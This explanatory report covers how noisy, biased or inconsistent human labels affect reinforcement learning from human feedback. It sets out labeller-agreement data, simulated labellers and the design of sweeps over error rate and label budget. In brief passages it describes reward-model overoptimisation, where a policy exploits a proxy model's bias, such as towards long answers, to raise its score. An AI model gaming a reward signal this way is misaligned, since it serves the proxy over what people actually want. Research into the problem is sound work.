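# How suboptimal human feedback affects learning from human feedback

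## What is suboptimal human feedback, and how common is it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal defined by people's judgements of its behaviour, instead of by a reward function that an engineer writes in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups proposed independently in 2011. Researchers have since applied RLHF to robots, games, image generators and, most prominently, large language models. It is attractive because many goals are hard to define. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people who read two summaries can pick the better one.

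The people who give the feedback are called labellers, or annotators in much of the literature. They get tired, misread things and favour some styles over others, and their time costs money. Human feedback is suboptimal to the extent that their labels misstate or leave out what people want from the system.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

OpenAI's early work on summarisation is a useful example because *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports both the training procedure and unusually detailed figures on the labellers. The team started with a language model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. This model was the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a system that chooses outputs, which here are summaries. For each post, the team gathered summaries from the policy and other sources, including the original poster's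 own summary, and a labeller chose the better of two. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, on about 65,000 of these choices to give any summary a single score. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that its summaries scored higher. A team can then collect new comparisons from the improved policy and repeat the process.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, which is what training is meant to increase. For Stiennon and colleagues, the true reward was how faithfully a summary conveys a post to someone who sees only the summary. They hired labellers because no program could compute this.

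A reward model is only trustworthy for text that resembles what labellers have compared, so the policy should not wander too far from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the proxy reward r:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model does. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the starting model would rarely produce. The coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.05, the two final policies had K values of 14 and 18.

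Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without further training. It generates n summaries from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This also shifts the output distribution, by K = log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8 and only 5.2 for n = 512. K can therefore be used to compare how strongly the two methods optimise against a reward model, although equal values of K need not have equal effects.

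Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates the policy directly on the preference pairs. DPO uses the same pairs a reward model would be trained on, so any flaws in the labels still affect the policy.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into numbers, reward-model training needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring output A to output B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

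P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)]))

The rationality parameter β describes how strongly a labeller's choices depend on the rewards. At β = 0, the labeller picks at random. At β = 1, if two outputs' rewards differ by 1, the labeller prefers the better output 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73% of the time. At β = 5, this rises to 99%. Close pairs are hard for every labeller. With β = 1 and a difference of 0.1, the labeller prefers the better output only 52% of the time.

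Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, since doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Reward-model training therefore fixes β at 1 and lets the scores absorb the rest. It then minimises this loss over the labelled pairs:

loss = −average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the reward model scores summary A one point higher than summary B. If the labeller chose A, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss. If the labeller chose B, it contributes 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The loss is the same whether the labeller chose B after spotting a flaw in A or by clicking the wrong button.

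### Four shortfalls

Random error is independent of what the labeller is judging. Liu and colleagues model it with a labeller who either reads a pair carefully or flips a coin. A labeller who flips the coin on a fifth of the pairs mislabels a tenth of the clear-cut ones. These mistakes don't favour any particular kind of output, so they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate.

Systematic error depends on features of the output, so it recurs whenever those features do. A common example is that longer answers look more helpful, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a source of error in preference data. In an OpenAI project that preceded the summarisation work, labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, while the researchers thought many of the results were fairly poor. A reward model can learn habits like these as readily as it learns anything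 else about quality, and more labels from the same people only reinforce them. Labellers' habits can also drift over time. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by including a standard type of comparison in most batches, and the preference rate on it stayed roughly constant.

A third shortfall is that labellers can compare only a tiny share of the outputs a policy might produce, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. This would be a problem even if every label were correct. When Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised accuracy at predicting human choices by only about 1.1%.

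Some pairs have no single correct answer. In one of the Reddit posts, a woman was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. Neither group clearly made a mistake, because the instructions required both accuracy and coverage but included no exact rule for trading them off. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, and disagreement from beliefs and experience as information worth keeping.

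### Why disagreement is not an error rate

The error rate, ε, is the share of labels that contradict the true reward. Measuring it requires an answer key, so most projects instead publish the agreement between labelers, which takes only two people to measure.

Under strict assumptions, one can convert agreement into error. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two labellers each get it wrong with probability ε, independently and equally often on all pairs. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

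agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An agreement rate of 72% then implies an error rate of about 17%. The true error rate is higher than the formula gives if labellers share a bias toward long answers, because they will agree with each other while both are wrong. It is lower if some disagreements reflect different but reasonable tastes rather than mistakes.

The figures that Stiennon and colleagues collected show how much depends on who judges and on what.

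| Who judged | Which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller and researcher | Two summaries from the same supervised model | 77% (± 2) |
| Two researchers | The same | 73% (± 4) |
| Two labellers | Training data | 72% |
| Two researchers | Hardest: two summaries from one RL-trained policy | about 65% |
| Two researchers | Easiest: a model's summary against a human's | about 80% |
| Two researchers | Pairs that they had discussed together | about 95% |

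Labellers agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The same arithmetic would give error rates of about 16% for researchers and about 10% for labellers, which is strange if the researchers' judgments are treated as correct. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may well be due to chance, but the 77% agreement between labellers and researchers clearly doesn't measure labellers' absolute accuracy.

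The jump to 95% after discussion suggests that much of the disagreement among researchers came from details that one of them had overlooked, since discussion would not usually resolve settled differences of taste. Some of the increase may be due to conformity. The researchers were also colleagues with a shared idea of what a summary is for, and strangers judging political or emotional questions might agree much less after discussion.

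### Agreement in current preference data

Since 2020, the responses in preference data have come from stronger models, and some projects have recruited labellers with degrees or work experience in the subject. Agreement still varies widely with the task. In *TaP* (2025), human labellers agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of language-model responses. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

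In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why people disagree by examining the individual judgements behind two datasets that several labellers had marked. Labellers preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving aside pairs on which everyone's preference was slight. The researchers sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and ambiguous prompts to about a fifth of each. Factual errors and broken outputs contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than mistakes.

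That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of three of the paper's authors, who agreed only moderately about the causes. Preferences for longer answers are also hard to classify. A reader may pick the longer answer because they want detail, which is a real preference, or because they are in a hurry and mistake length for thoroughness, which is a systematic error. The label is the same in both cases. Reward models do not help to tell them apart. The ones that Zhang and colleagues trained produced similar score differences for pairs on which people disagreed and pairs on which they agreed.

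Some published agreement scores are much higher than these, but scores calculated after filtering out disagreements are a poor guide to how often people agree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. The team collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even those three differed widely. They report 0.878 for an earlier set, HelpSteer2-Preference, which went through the same filter. Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with every judgement included, although the comparison is not exact because they derived preferences from separate helpfulness scores.

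Filtering of this sort removes real differences of opinion along with careless labels, and these differences are large. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday prompts, written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied substantially within every country. The open-ended English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of these preferences. Even a careful labeller may be unable to express what she wants by choosing between two such model responses.

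### Labellers who contradict themselves

Comparing ratings from the same person avoids the problem of differing tastes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which one labeller had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%. One labeller rated the same exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100, and a reworded version at 0.

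These percentages do not translate into ε, because they come from ratings rather than comparisons and because similar prompts are not always equivalent. Labellers with above-median inconsistency also rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and inconsistency that leans in one direction does not average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing such labellers produces a better reward model.

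### Estimates of the error rate itself

Liu and colleagues cite noise above 20% in many preference datasets, but they point out that preference data typically have no true label, so any such estimate must rely on a proxy for one.

Simulated robotics is an exception, because each task comes with a programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human labels against that reward on two datasets in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons. The paper treats this as very noisy labelling, but random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the samples were small, people were probably responding to something that the programmed reward does not capture, so a high error rate measured this way may reflect flaws in the reward rather than in the labels.

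*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab, a program that flags labels as probably wrong, to four text datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, whose makers trained and screened their labellers, and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled. In two older datasets, it flagged 39.0% of HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot comparisons from 2022, and 47.8% of SHP, which draws on online forums. These are estimates made without checking the flagged items by hand. An error rate of 48% would make SHP's labels almost worthless, but the high figures may instead come from how Pan and colleagues frame the task. They score responses one at a time, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses was preferred, and a decent response that lost to a better one can easily look mislabelled when scored alone.

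### What experiments vary

Experiments on suboptimal feedback reduce the problem to three quantities. Labeller quality is the error rate ε or the rationality parameter β, and whether errors are random or systematic. The label budget M is the number of comparisons available, or the money to buy them. The gap between proxy and true reward depends on both, and it can widen as K grows and the policy moves away from the outputs that labellers saw. With human labellers, only M is known exactly. Researchers need a true reward they can compute to set ε or measure the gap, so most of the evidence comes from simulated labellers.

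## How do researchers simulate an imperfect labeller?

A simulated labeller is a program that judges outputs in place of a person. It needs a standard for which output is better and, usually, a rule for sometimes getting the answer wrong. Researchers build these programs in four main ways, which differ mostly in where the standard comes from.

### Four kinds of simulated labeller

The simplest simulated labeller is a script that reads the environment's own reward. Simulated robots and video games have a programmed reward, such as points for walking forward at the right speed. The learner never sees this reward. The script adds it up over two short clips of behaviour, picks the clip with the higher total, and may then corrupt the answer. The experimenter can therefore set the error rate and score the trained policy without asking anyone. Experimenters who use such a script assume that the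 programmed reward is what people want, which can be false even in simulation. In the pen-manipulation tasks described earlier, people's labels contradicted the programmed reward more than half the time.

Text has no programmed reward, so some researchers use a gold reward model. They train a large reward model on human comparisons, freeze it, and use it to label pairs of responses. A smaller proxy learns from those labels, and the gold model scores the final policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design to measure overoptimisation. This design treats the gold model's score as the truth, even if the model learned a bias towards long answers from its own labellers. A policy that exploits that bias gets a higher score, which counts as an improvement.

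A third option is to prompt a language model with two responses and ask which is better, as AlpacaFarm does to imitate a pool of human annotators. The experimenter can reword the prompt or flip some of the answers at random, but cannot set the overall error rate to 10% without an explicit true reward to check the answers against. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by using language models as labellers in simulated robotics, where the answers can be checked against the programmed reward. They expected the models to favour whatever is easy to see in a clip over what matters for the task, and report that the models' errors do resemble errors tied to features of the clips.

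The last kind is a smaller model whose mistakes stand in for those of a weak supervisor. Researchers choose a task with known answers, train a small model on some of those answers, and use its labels on new examples to train a larger model. The true reward is agreement with the held-back answers. Researchers vary labeller quality by changing the small model, then measure its error rate. The method's weakness is that a small model may not fail where a person would. It may get questions wrong that people find easy and do well on ones that they find tedious.

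Scripts give the experimenter the most control, and most of the detailed work on types of labelling error uses them.

### Early simulations of rating feedback

Some early scripts judged one output at a time instead of comparing two. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) studied how an agent should use comments of "right" and "wrong" while it also learns from a game's score. A person first marked the best action in every state of tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. After each of the agent's actions, the script commented with probability L, and the comment agreed with the marked answer with probability C, which they called the consistency of the feedback. C is 1 − ε in this report's notation, so C = 0.8 means that one comment in five is wrong.

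Their learning algorithm, Advise, uses C to decide how far to trust the comments. If an action has received Δ more "right" comments than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

A lead of two gives 94% when C is 0.8, but only 60% when C is 0.55. With constant, error-free comments, Advise learned both games much faster than an agent without feedback. With constant comments at C = 0.55, Advise did about as well as the agent without feedback, while three rival methods, which converted the comments into numerical rewards, did worse than that agent in Pac-Man.

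Advise had an advantage in that comparison because the experimenters gave it the true value of C. When C was 0.8 and they gave it 0.55 instead, it lost nearly all the benefit of the feedback. Giving it 1.0 made it learn faster in these two games, although Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare. Their simulated person always knows the right answer, and errors enter only between what the person means and what the agent receives, so a person who misunderstands the game would need a different model.

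Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, moved from right-or-wrong comments to scores. A translation system produced one translation of each sentence and received one rating. The true reward was sentence-level BLEU, a measure of how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. If s is that score on a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated rater distorted it in one of three ways:

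- A coarse rater rounds the score to the nearest of a few levels: round(g·s)/g. With g = 5, there are six levels, and a score of 0.38 becomes 0.4.
- A noisy rater draws a rating from a normal distribution centred on the true score, with variance λ·v(s).
- A skewed rater reports s^ρ. Values of ρ above 1 make the rater harsh, and values below 1 make the rater generous. At ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 drops to 0.008.

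Nguyen and colleagues derived v(s) from human ratings. They took 7,200 translated sentences that several crowdworkers had each rated out of 100, treated each sentence's average rating as its true score, and measured how widely individual ratings spread around it. The standard deviation was about 6 points for translations averaging 10, and over 30 points for those averaging 50. Setting λ to 1 reproduces this spread.

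Without distortion, training on the ratings raised the average BLEU score by 2.82 points for German to English and 1.08 for Chinese to English. Using six or more rating levels preserved the whole gain. Most amounts of skew preserved at least 90% of it, although the harshest raters cut it by 35% for Chinese. Noise did the most damage. About a fifth of the human variance caused no loss, but the full human level cut the gain by around 30%. The paper's summary that performance does not significantly degrade under realistic noise understates this loss, although the system still improved.

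Skew probably did little harm because it keeps translations in the right order. A harsh rater scores everything low but still scores the better translation higher. If the same rater compared two translations directly, the skew would have no effect. Noise can reverse the order, so it affects comparisons too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their simulated noise depends only on translation quality, whereas real raters may find some sentences harder to judge than others.

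### The SimTeacher algorithm

By 2021, researchers were training simulated robots on comparisons between clips, and they usually tested their methods with a script that never made labelling mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) replaced that script with a set of imperfect ones in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences. An algorithm called SimTeacher produces the benchmark's labels.

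SimTeacher receives two clips, A and B, each H steps long, together with the true reward r at every step. It then works through the following steps:

1. Add up the true reward over each clip. If even the higher total is below a threshold, δ_skip, discard the pair without a label.
2. If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, δ_equal, call it a tie. The label is (0.5, 0.5), which gives each clip half a vote.
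3. Otherwise, draw a preference at random, choosing A with the probability described below.
4. With probability ε, reverse that preference. Return the result as (1, 0) for A or (0, 1) for B.

The probability in step 3 comes from the Bradley–Terry model, with a discounted total, G, as each clip's reward:

G = γ^(H−1)·r₁ + γ^(H−2)·r₂ + … + γ·r_(H−1) + r_H

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher gives to earlier parts of the clip. The last timestep counts in full, and each earlier timestep counts γ times as much as the one after it. When γ is 1, G is the total reward. The thresholds in steps 1 and 2 always use the undiscounted totals. SimTeacher never flips a skip or a tie.

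Lee and colleagues start from an oracle, which always picks the clip with the higher total reward, and change one thing at a time to get six teachers. Suppose clip A earns 3, 2 and 1 over three steps, while clip B earns 1, 2 and 2.9.

| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Answer for A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None (β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, thresholds at 0) | A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A 52.5% of the time |
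| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A 90% of the time |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | A, unless both totals are below δ_skip |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | A tie if δ_equal is above 0.1 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

The oracle compares 6 with 5.9 and picks A. The stochastic teacher's choice is close to a coin flip because the totals differ by only 0.1. The mistake teacher picks B a tenth of the time, and would do so even if A were better by 100. The myopic teacher multiplies the three rewards by 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Clip A's total becomes 2.43 + 1.8 + 1 = 5.23 and clip B's becomes 0.81 + 1.8 + 2.9 = 5.51, so it picks B every time, and collecting more labels would not correct the error.

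In real tasks, the discount has a stronger effect because the clips are longer. B-Pref's walking clips last 50 steps, and at γ = 0.9 the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. The first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight.

The skip and equal thresholds also change as the agent learns. Reward scales differ between tasks, so Lee and colleagues set each threshold to a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of that length. If that average were 6 in the example, the threshold would be 0.6. The equal teacher would call A and B a tie. The skip teacher would still label them, because it discards a pair only when both totals are below 0.6. As the policy improves, the threshold rises, so at least one clip needs a higher total for the skip teacher to label the pair.

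Researchers can combine the teachers. At β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the chance of picking A falls to 0.9 × 52.5% + 0.1 × 47.5% = 52%. Lee and colleagues tested each change separately to measure its effect, and they acknowledge that perhaps no single teacher matches how people behave. Unlike the spread in Nguyen and colleagues' ratings, the values 1, 0.1 and 0.9 do not come from human data.

### What B-Pref found

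Lee and colleagues tested the teachers on four tasks. In two, a simulated robot learns to walk on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm learns to press a button (Button Press) or sweep an object into a target area (Sweep Into). The label budgets ranged from 500 to 2,000 comparisons for the walking tasks and from 10,000 to 20,000 for the arm tasks.

The researchers compared two learning methods. PrefPPO updates a 2017 method with a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm. PEBBLE first explores without any labels, then rescores all of its past experience whenever the reward model changes. The researchers ran each method ten times in each condition and reported the average of the middle half of the runs, to limit the effect of unusually good or bad ones. For the walking tasks, they divided each agent's true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true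 reward. For the arm tasks, they used the success rate.

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most conditions. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, which never prefer the worse clip, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers, which sometimes do.

More surprisingly, the skip and equal teachers sometimes beat the oracle in harder environments such as Quadruped, though Lee and colleagues do not claim this as a general rule. A plausible explanation is that a correct label can still mislead the reward model about how much better one clip is. The oracle gives the same label to 6 against 5.9 as to 6 against 0, and in both cases training pushes the two scores apart. A tie pulls the scores together, which is closer to the truth for the first pair. Skipping may help for a related reason. If a four-legged robot falls over in both clips, the oracle still has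 to pick a winner, and the reward model may learn from some trivial difference between them.

Another B-Pref experiment supports the idea that ties are informative. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 2,000 comparisons in Quadruped from the equal teacher and varied how it selected the pairs to be compared. Selecting pairs on which the reward model was uncertain produced more ties than selecting pairs at random, yet the resulting policies earned more reward.

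B-Pref's teachers are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same kinds of error to yes-or-no feedback and gives each simulated user a separate scoring rule. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested their method mainly on the mistake teacher, citing B-Pref as evidence that even 10% wrong labels can dramatically reduce performance. They argue that a method that copes with the most damaging errors should adapt easily to milder ones. This assumption is risky because the mistake teacher's errors have no pattern, and a method that detects isolated wrong labels may not detect many wrong labels that agree with one another.

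### Why equal error rates can hide different errors

Two teachers can have the same error rate and make very different mistakes. Suppose an experiment has 100 pairs, of which 20 are close, with a true reward difference of 0.1, and 80 are clear, with a difference of 5. The stochastic teacher at β = 1 gets 47.5% of the close pairs wrong but only 0.7% of the clear ones. The mistake teacher at ε = 0.1 gets 10% of each group wrong. Both mislabel about 10 pairs on average.

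| Teacher | Wrong labels on 20 close pairs | Wrong labels on 80 clear pairs | Total wrong | Sum of reward differences on wrongly labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, β = 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Mistake, ε = 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 40.2 |

Both teachers have an error rate of 10%, but the mistake teacher's errors involve eleven times as much reward. Preferring a robot on its back to one that is walking could harm the agent's learning much more than preferring a slightly worse clip, which does little harm.

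The stochastic teacher's errors also match the error model assumed in training, which fixes β at 1. If this teacher labelled the same pairs many times, a close pair would split 52.5% to 47.5% and a clear pair 99.3% to 0.7%, and training could recover the reward differences of 0.1 and 5 from those splits. The mistake teacher would split every pair 90% to 10%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that split implies a reward difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, however large the real difference is. No set of scores can fit this for every pair, because if A scores 2.2 more than B and B scores 2.2 more than C, then A scores 4.4 more than C.

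This argument assumes plenty of labels. B-Pref's label budgets were small, and the stochastic teacher's label on a close pair is hardly more informative than a coin flip, which may be why that teacher still hurt learning.

Results from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with the arithmetic but not conclusive. On Button Press, standard learners succeeded 71.8% of the time with a stochastic teacher and 16.0% of the time with a mistake teacher at ε = 0.1. However, Cao and colleagues trained PEBBLE for 300,000 steps with the stochastic teacher and a different learner, MRN, for 500,000 steps with the mistake teacher. They also did not adjust the stochastic teacher's error rate to 10%. These differences could explain some of the gap.

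The same β can produce different error rates, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the two-clip example by ten would raise the stochastic teacher's chance of picking A from 52.5% to 73%. Lee and colleagues rescaled their skip and equal thresholds to account for differences in reward scale between their four tasks, but they kept β = 1 for all of them. Their stochastic teacher may therefore have been much less accurate in some tasks than in others.

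The choice of pairs also affects how often some simulated labellers make errors. The equal teacher marked more ties when asked about uncertain pairs, which means that more of those pairs were close. A stochastic teacher would mislabel more of them than of randomly chosen pairs, even with the same β, while a mistake teacher's error rate would not change. A method for choosing informative questions can therefore look worse with one simulated labeller than with another, even if the two have equal error rates on random pairs.

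### Scripts whose errors depend on what they see

The myopic teacher is the only one of B-Pref's six that is biased towards a particular kind of clip. Newer scripted teachers add other patterns of error. Li and colleagues start from an oracle and flip each label with a probability that can depend on the pair of clips. A constant probability gives B-Pref's mistake teacher, which they compare with several alternatives at error rates from 10% to 40%.

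One alternative makes more mistakes when two clips look alike. In Li and colleagues' example, the chance of flipping the label is 1/d², capped at 1, where d is the distance between the clips' recorded states and actions. At a distance of 3, the teacher is wrong 11% of the time. Another alternative flips labels when the forces at the robot's joints differ greatly between the clips, on the theory that violent movement looks unstable and is hard to judge. A third flips the labels on the pairs that the reward model currently finds hardest to separate. Li and colleagues also combine this third approach with the others by giving each pair a weighted score.

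These teachers are more realistic than uniform flips in which pairs they mislabel, but less realistic in how often they mislabel them. A person who cannot tell two clips apart will guess and be right about half the time. But the similarity teacher is always wrong when the distance is 1 or less, and the teacher that targets uncertain pairs is wrong on every pair it selects. To reach an error rate of 20%, the latter reverses the labels on a fifth of the pairs, whereas a person who guessed on the same pairs would have an error rate of 10%. Its errors also depend on the reward model, so two learners would receive different wrong labels from it.

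Random noise and bias are easier to separate in a smaller simulation. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes each output by 20 random numbers and defines the true reward as a weighted sum of them, r(x) = w·x. One simulated labeller adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to the difference in reward between two outputs before choosing one. Since these differences typically have a standard deviation of about 6.3, the noise should reverse only about 2.5% of the labels, nearly all on pairs with similar rewards.

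The other labeller has no noise but uses the weights w + μv instead of the true weights w, where v is a random direction of length 1 and μ sets the strength of the bias. At μ = 0, it is an oracle. As μ grows, it gives more credit to a combination of features that the true reward values differently. It disagrees with the true reward on a share of pairs equal to the angle between w and w + μv divided by 180°. If μv is as long as w and at right angles to it, the angle is 45° and the labeller is wrong on a quarter of pairs.

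## How should a sweep over labeller quality and label budget be designed?

A sweep is a set of training runs in which researchers vary certain factors step by step and measure the true reward in each run. Several ordinary set-up choices can make label quality seem to matter when it doesn't, or hide a real effect.

### Factors and controls

The main factors to vary are the type of labelling error, the error rate ε, the label budget M, the optimisation pressure K and the size of the reward model. The starting policy, the prompts, the source of the pairs and the test set should be the same in every run.

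*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) varied the size of the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. It then fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons.

Changing one factor in a sweep can accidentally change another. For example, a reward model trained on each comparison once makes four times as many updates when it has four times the data, so a better result might come from longer training instead of extra labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this and found that four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass. A single pass over four times as much data raised the score substantially, so the gain in their set-up came from the extra labels.

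Label noise needs a similar control. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) changed only the labels between the clean and noisy training runs. They kept the initial model, the comparisons and their order, and the test outputs the same.

### Why varying one factor at a time is not enough

Suppose a sweep produced the hypothetical scores below, as percentages of the score of a policy trained on the true reward.

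| Error rate | M = 500 | M = 1,000 | M = 2,000 | M = 4,000 | M = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 67 | 80 | 89 | 94 |
| 10% | 39 | 56 | 72 | 84 | 91 |
| 20% | 26 | 42 | 59 | 74 | 85 |
| 30% | 14 | 24 | 39 | 56 | 72 |
| 40% | 4 | 7 | 14 | 24 | 39 |

A researcher who varies one factor at a time might start from 8,000 clean labels and fill in only the top row and the last column, which takes nine combinations instead of 25. An error rate of 20% lowers the score by 9 points, and cutting the budget to 500 labels lowers it by 44. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 41 for 500 labels with 20% errors, but the actual score is 26. The factors interact, so the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here, errors lower the score far more when labels are scarce, and the nine combinations don't show this.

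In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested each kind of error separately, so their results cannot show whether, for example, random mistakes do more harm when the teacher is also short-sighted.

Sweeps have found interactions between label quality and budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained language models to classify text, using correct labels at a hypothetical price of $1 each and a weaker model's labels at $0.10 each. The best share of weak labels was 100% with a budget of $65, 90% with $257, 30% with $1,025 and zero with $4,097. A sweep at only one of these budgets would have found a mix that was not the best at the others.

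### A worked design

The table has five error rates and five budgets, or 25 combinations. Each budget is double the previous one because the benefit of extra labels usually depends on the proportional increase. Going from 500 to 1,000 labels tends to help much more than going from 7,500 to 8,000.

Training is partly random, so each combination needs several runs with different seeds (the numbers that start a program's random-number generator). With five seeds per combination, the sweep needs 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 reward models. Testing each reward model at four levels of K gives 125 × 4 = 500 measurements.

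Best-of-n sampling can cover the four levels of K with little compute. Setting n to 4, 16, 64 and 256 gives K of about 0.6, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5. The researcher can draw 256 outputs per test prompt once and score them with all 125 reward models. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because each reward model needs its own policy, but 125 training runs are enough if the researcher saves each policy as it reaches each level of K.

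The 500 measurements are not independent, because the same random variation in a reward model affects all four measurements taken from it. Each combination therefore still has a sample size of five, not 20.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) attributes the variation between runs to an agent's random starting weights and the data it happens to encounter. In a sweep over labels, each seed should therefore set the reward model's starting weights, the sample of pairs and the labelling errors. If it sets only the weights, the results will look more certain than they are. Using the same five seeds in every combination also makes comparisons more precise, because a seed that draws easy pairs draws them at every error rate, so the advantage cancels out.

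Extra factors multiply the number of reward models to train. Adding a second type of error requires 100 more reward models rather than 125, because the two types are identical at an error rate of zero. Training all 225 at three model sizes brings the total to 675.

Costs like these explain why many published sweeps are small. In a related study, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models to write code and corrupted the test results that served as the reward. Each run took about 64 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so 125 runs would have taken about 8,000 hours. They used several seeds for their most important settings and one for most of the rest. When money is short, testing fewer error rates or budgets is usually better than using fewer seeds. A sweep with three error rates, three budgets and five seeds needs only 45 reward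 models and can still reveal an interaction between error rate and budget.

### Reading an exchange rate

A full grid also shows how many poor labels it takes to replace one good label. In the table, 2,000 clean labels give a score of 80. With 20% errors, 4,000 labels give 74 and 8,000 give 85. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives about 5,800 labels for a score of 80. One clean label is therefore worth about 2.9 labels with 20% errors, so clean labels are worth buying if they cost less than about 2.9 times as much.

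Connecting the points that score 80 gives a line of equal performance. It passes through 2,000 labels at 0% errors, about 3,200 at 10% and about 5,800 at 20%. At 30%, even 8,000 labels give a score of only 72, so the sweep shows only that the exchange rate there is above 4.

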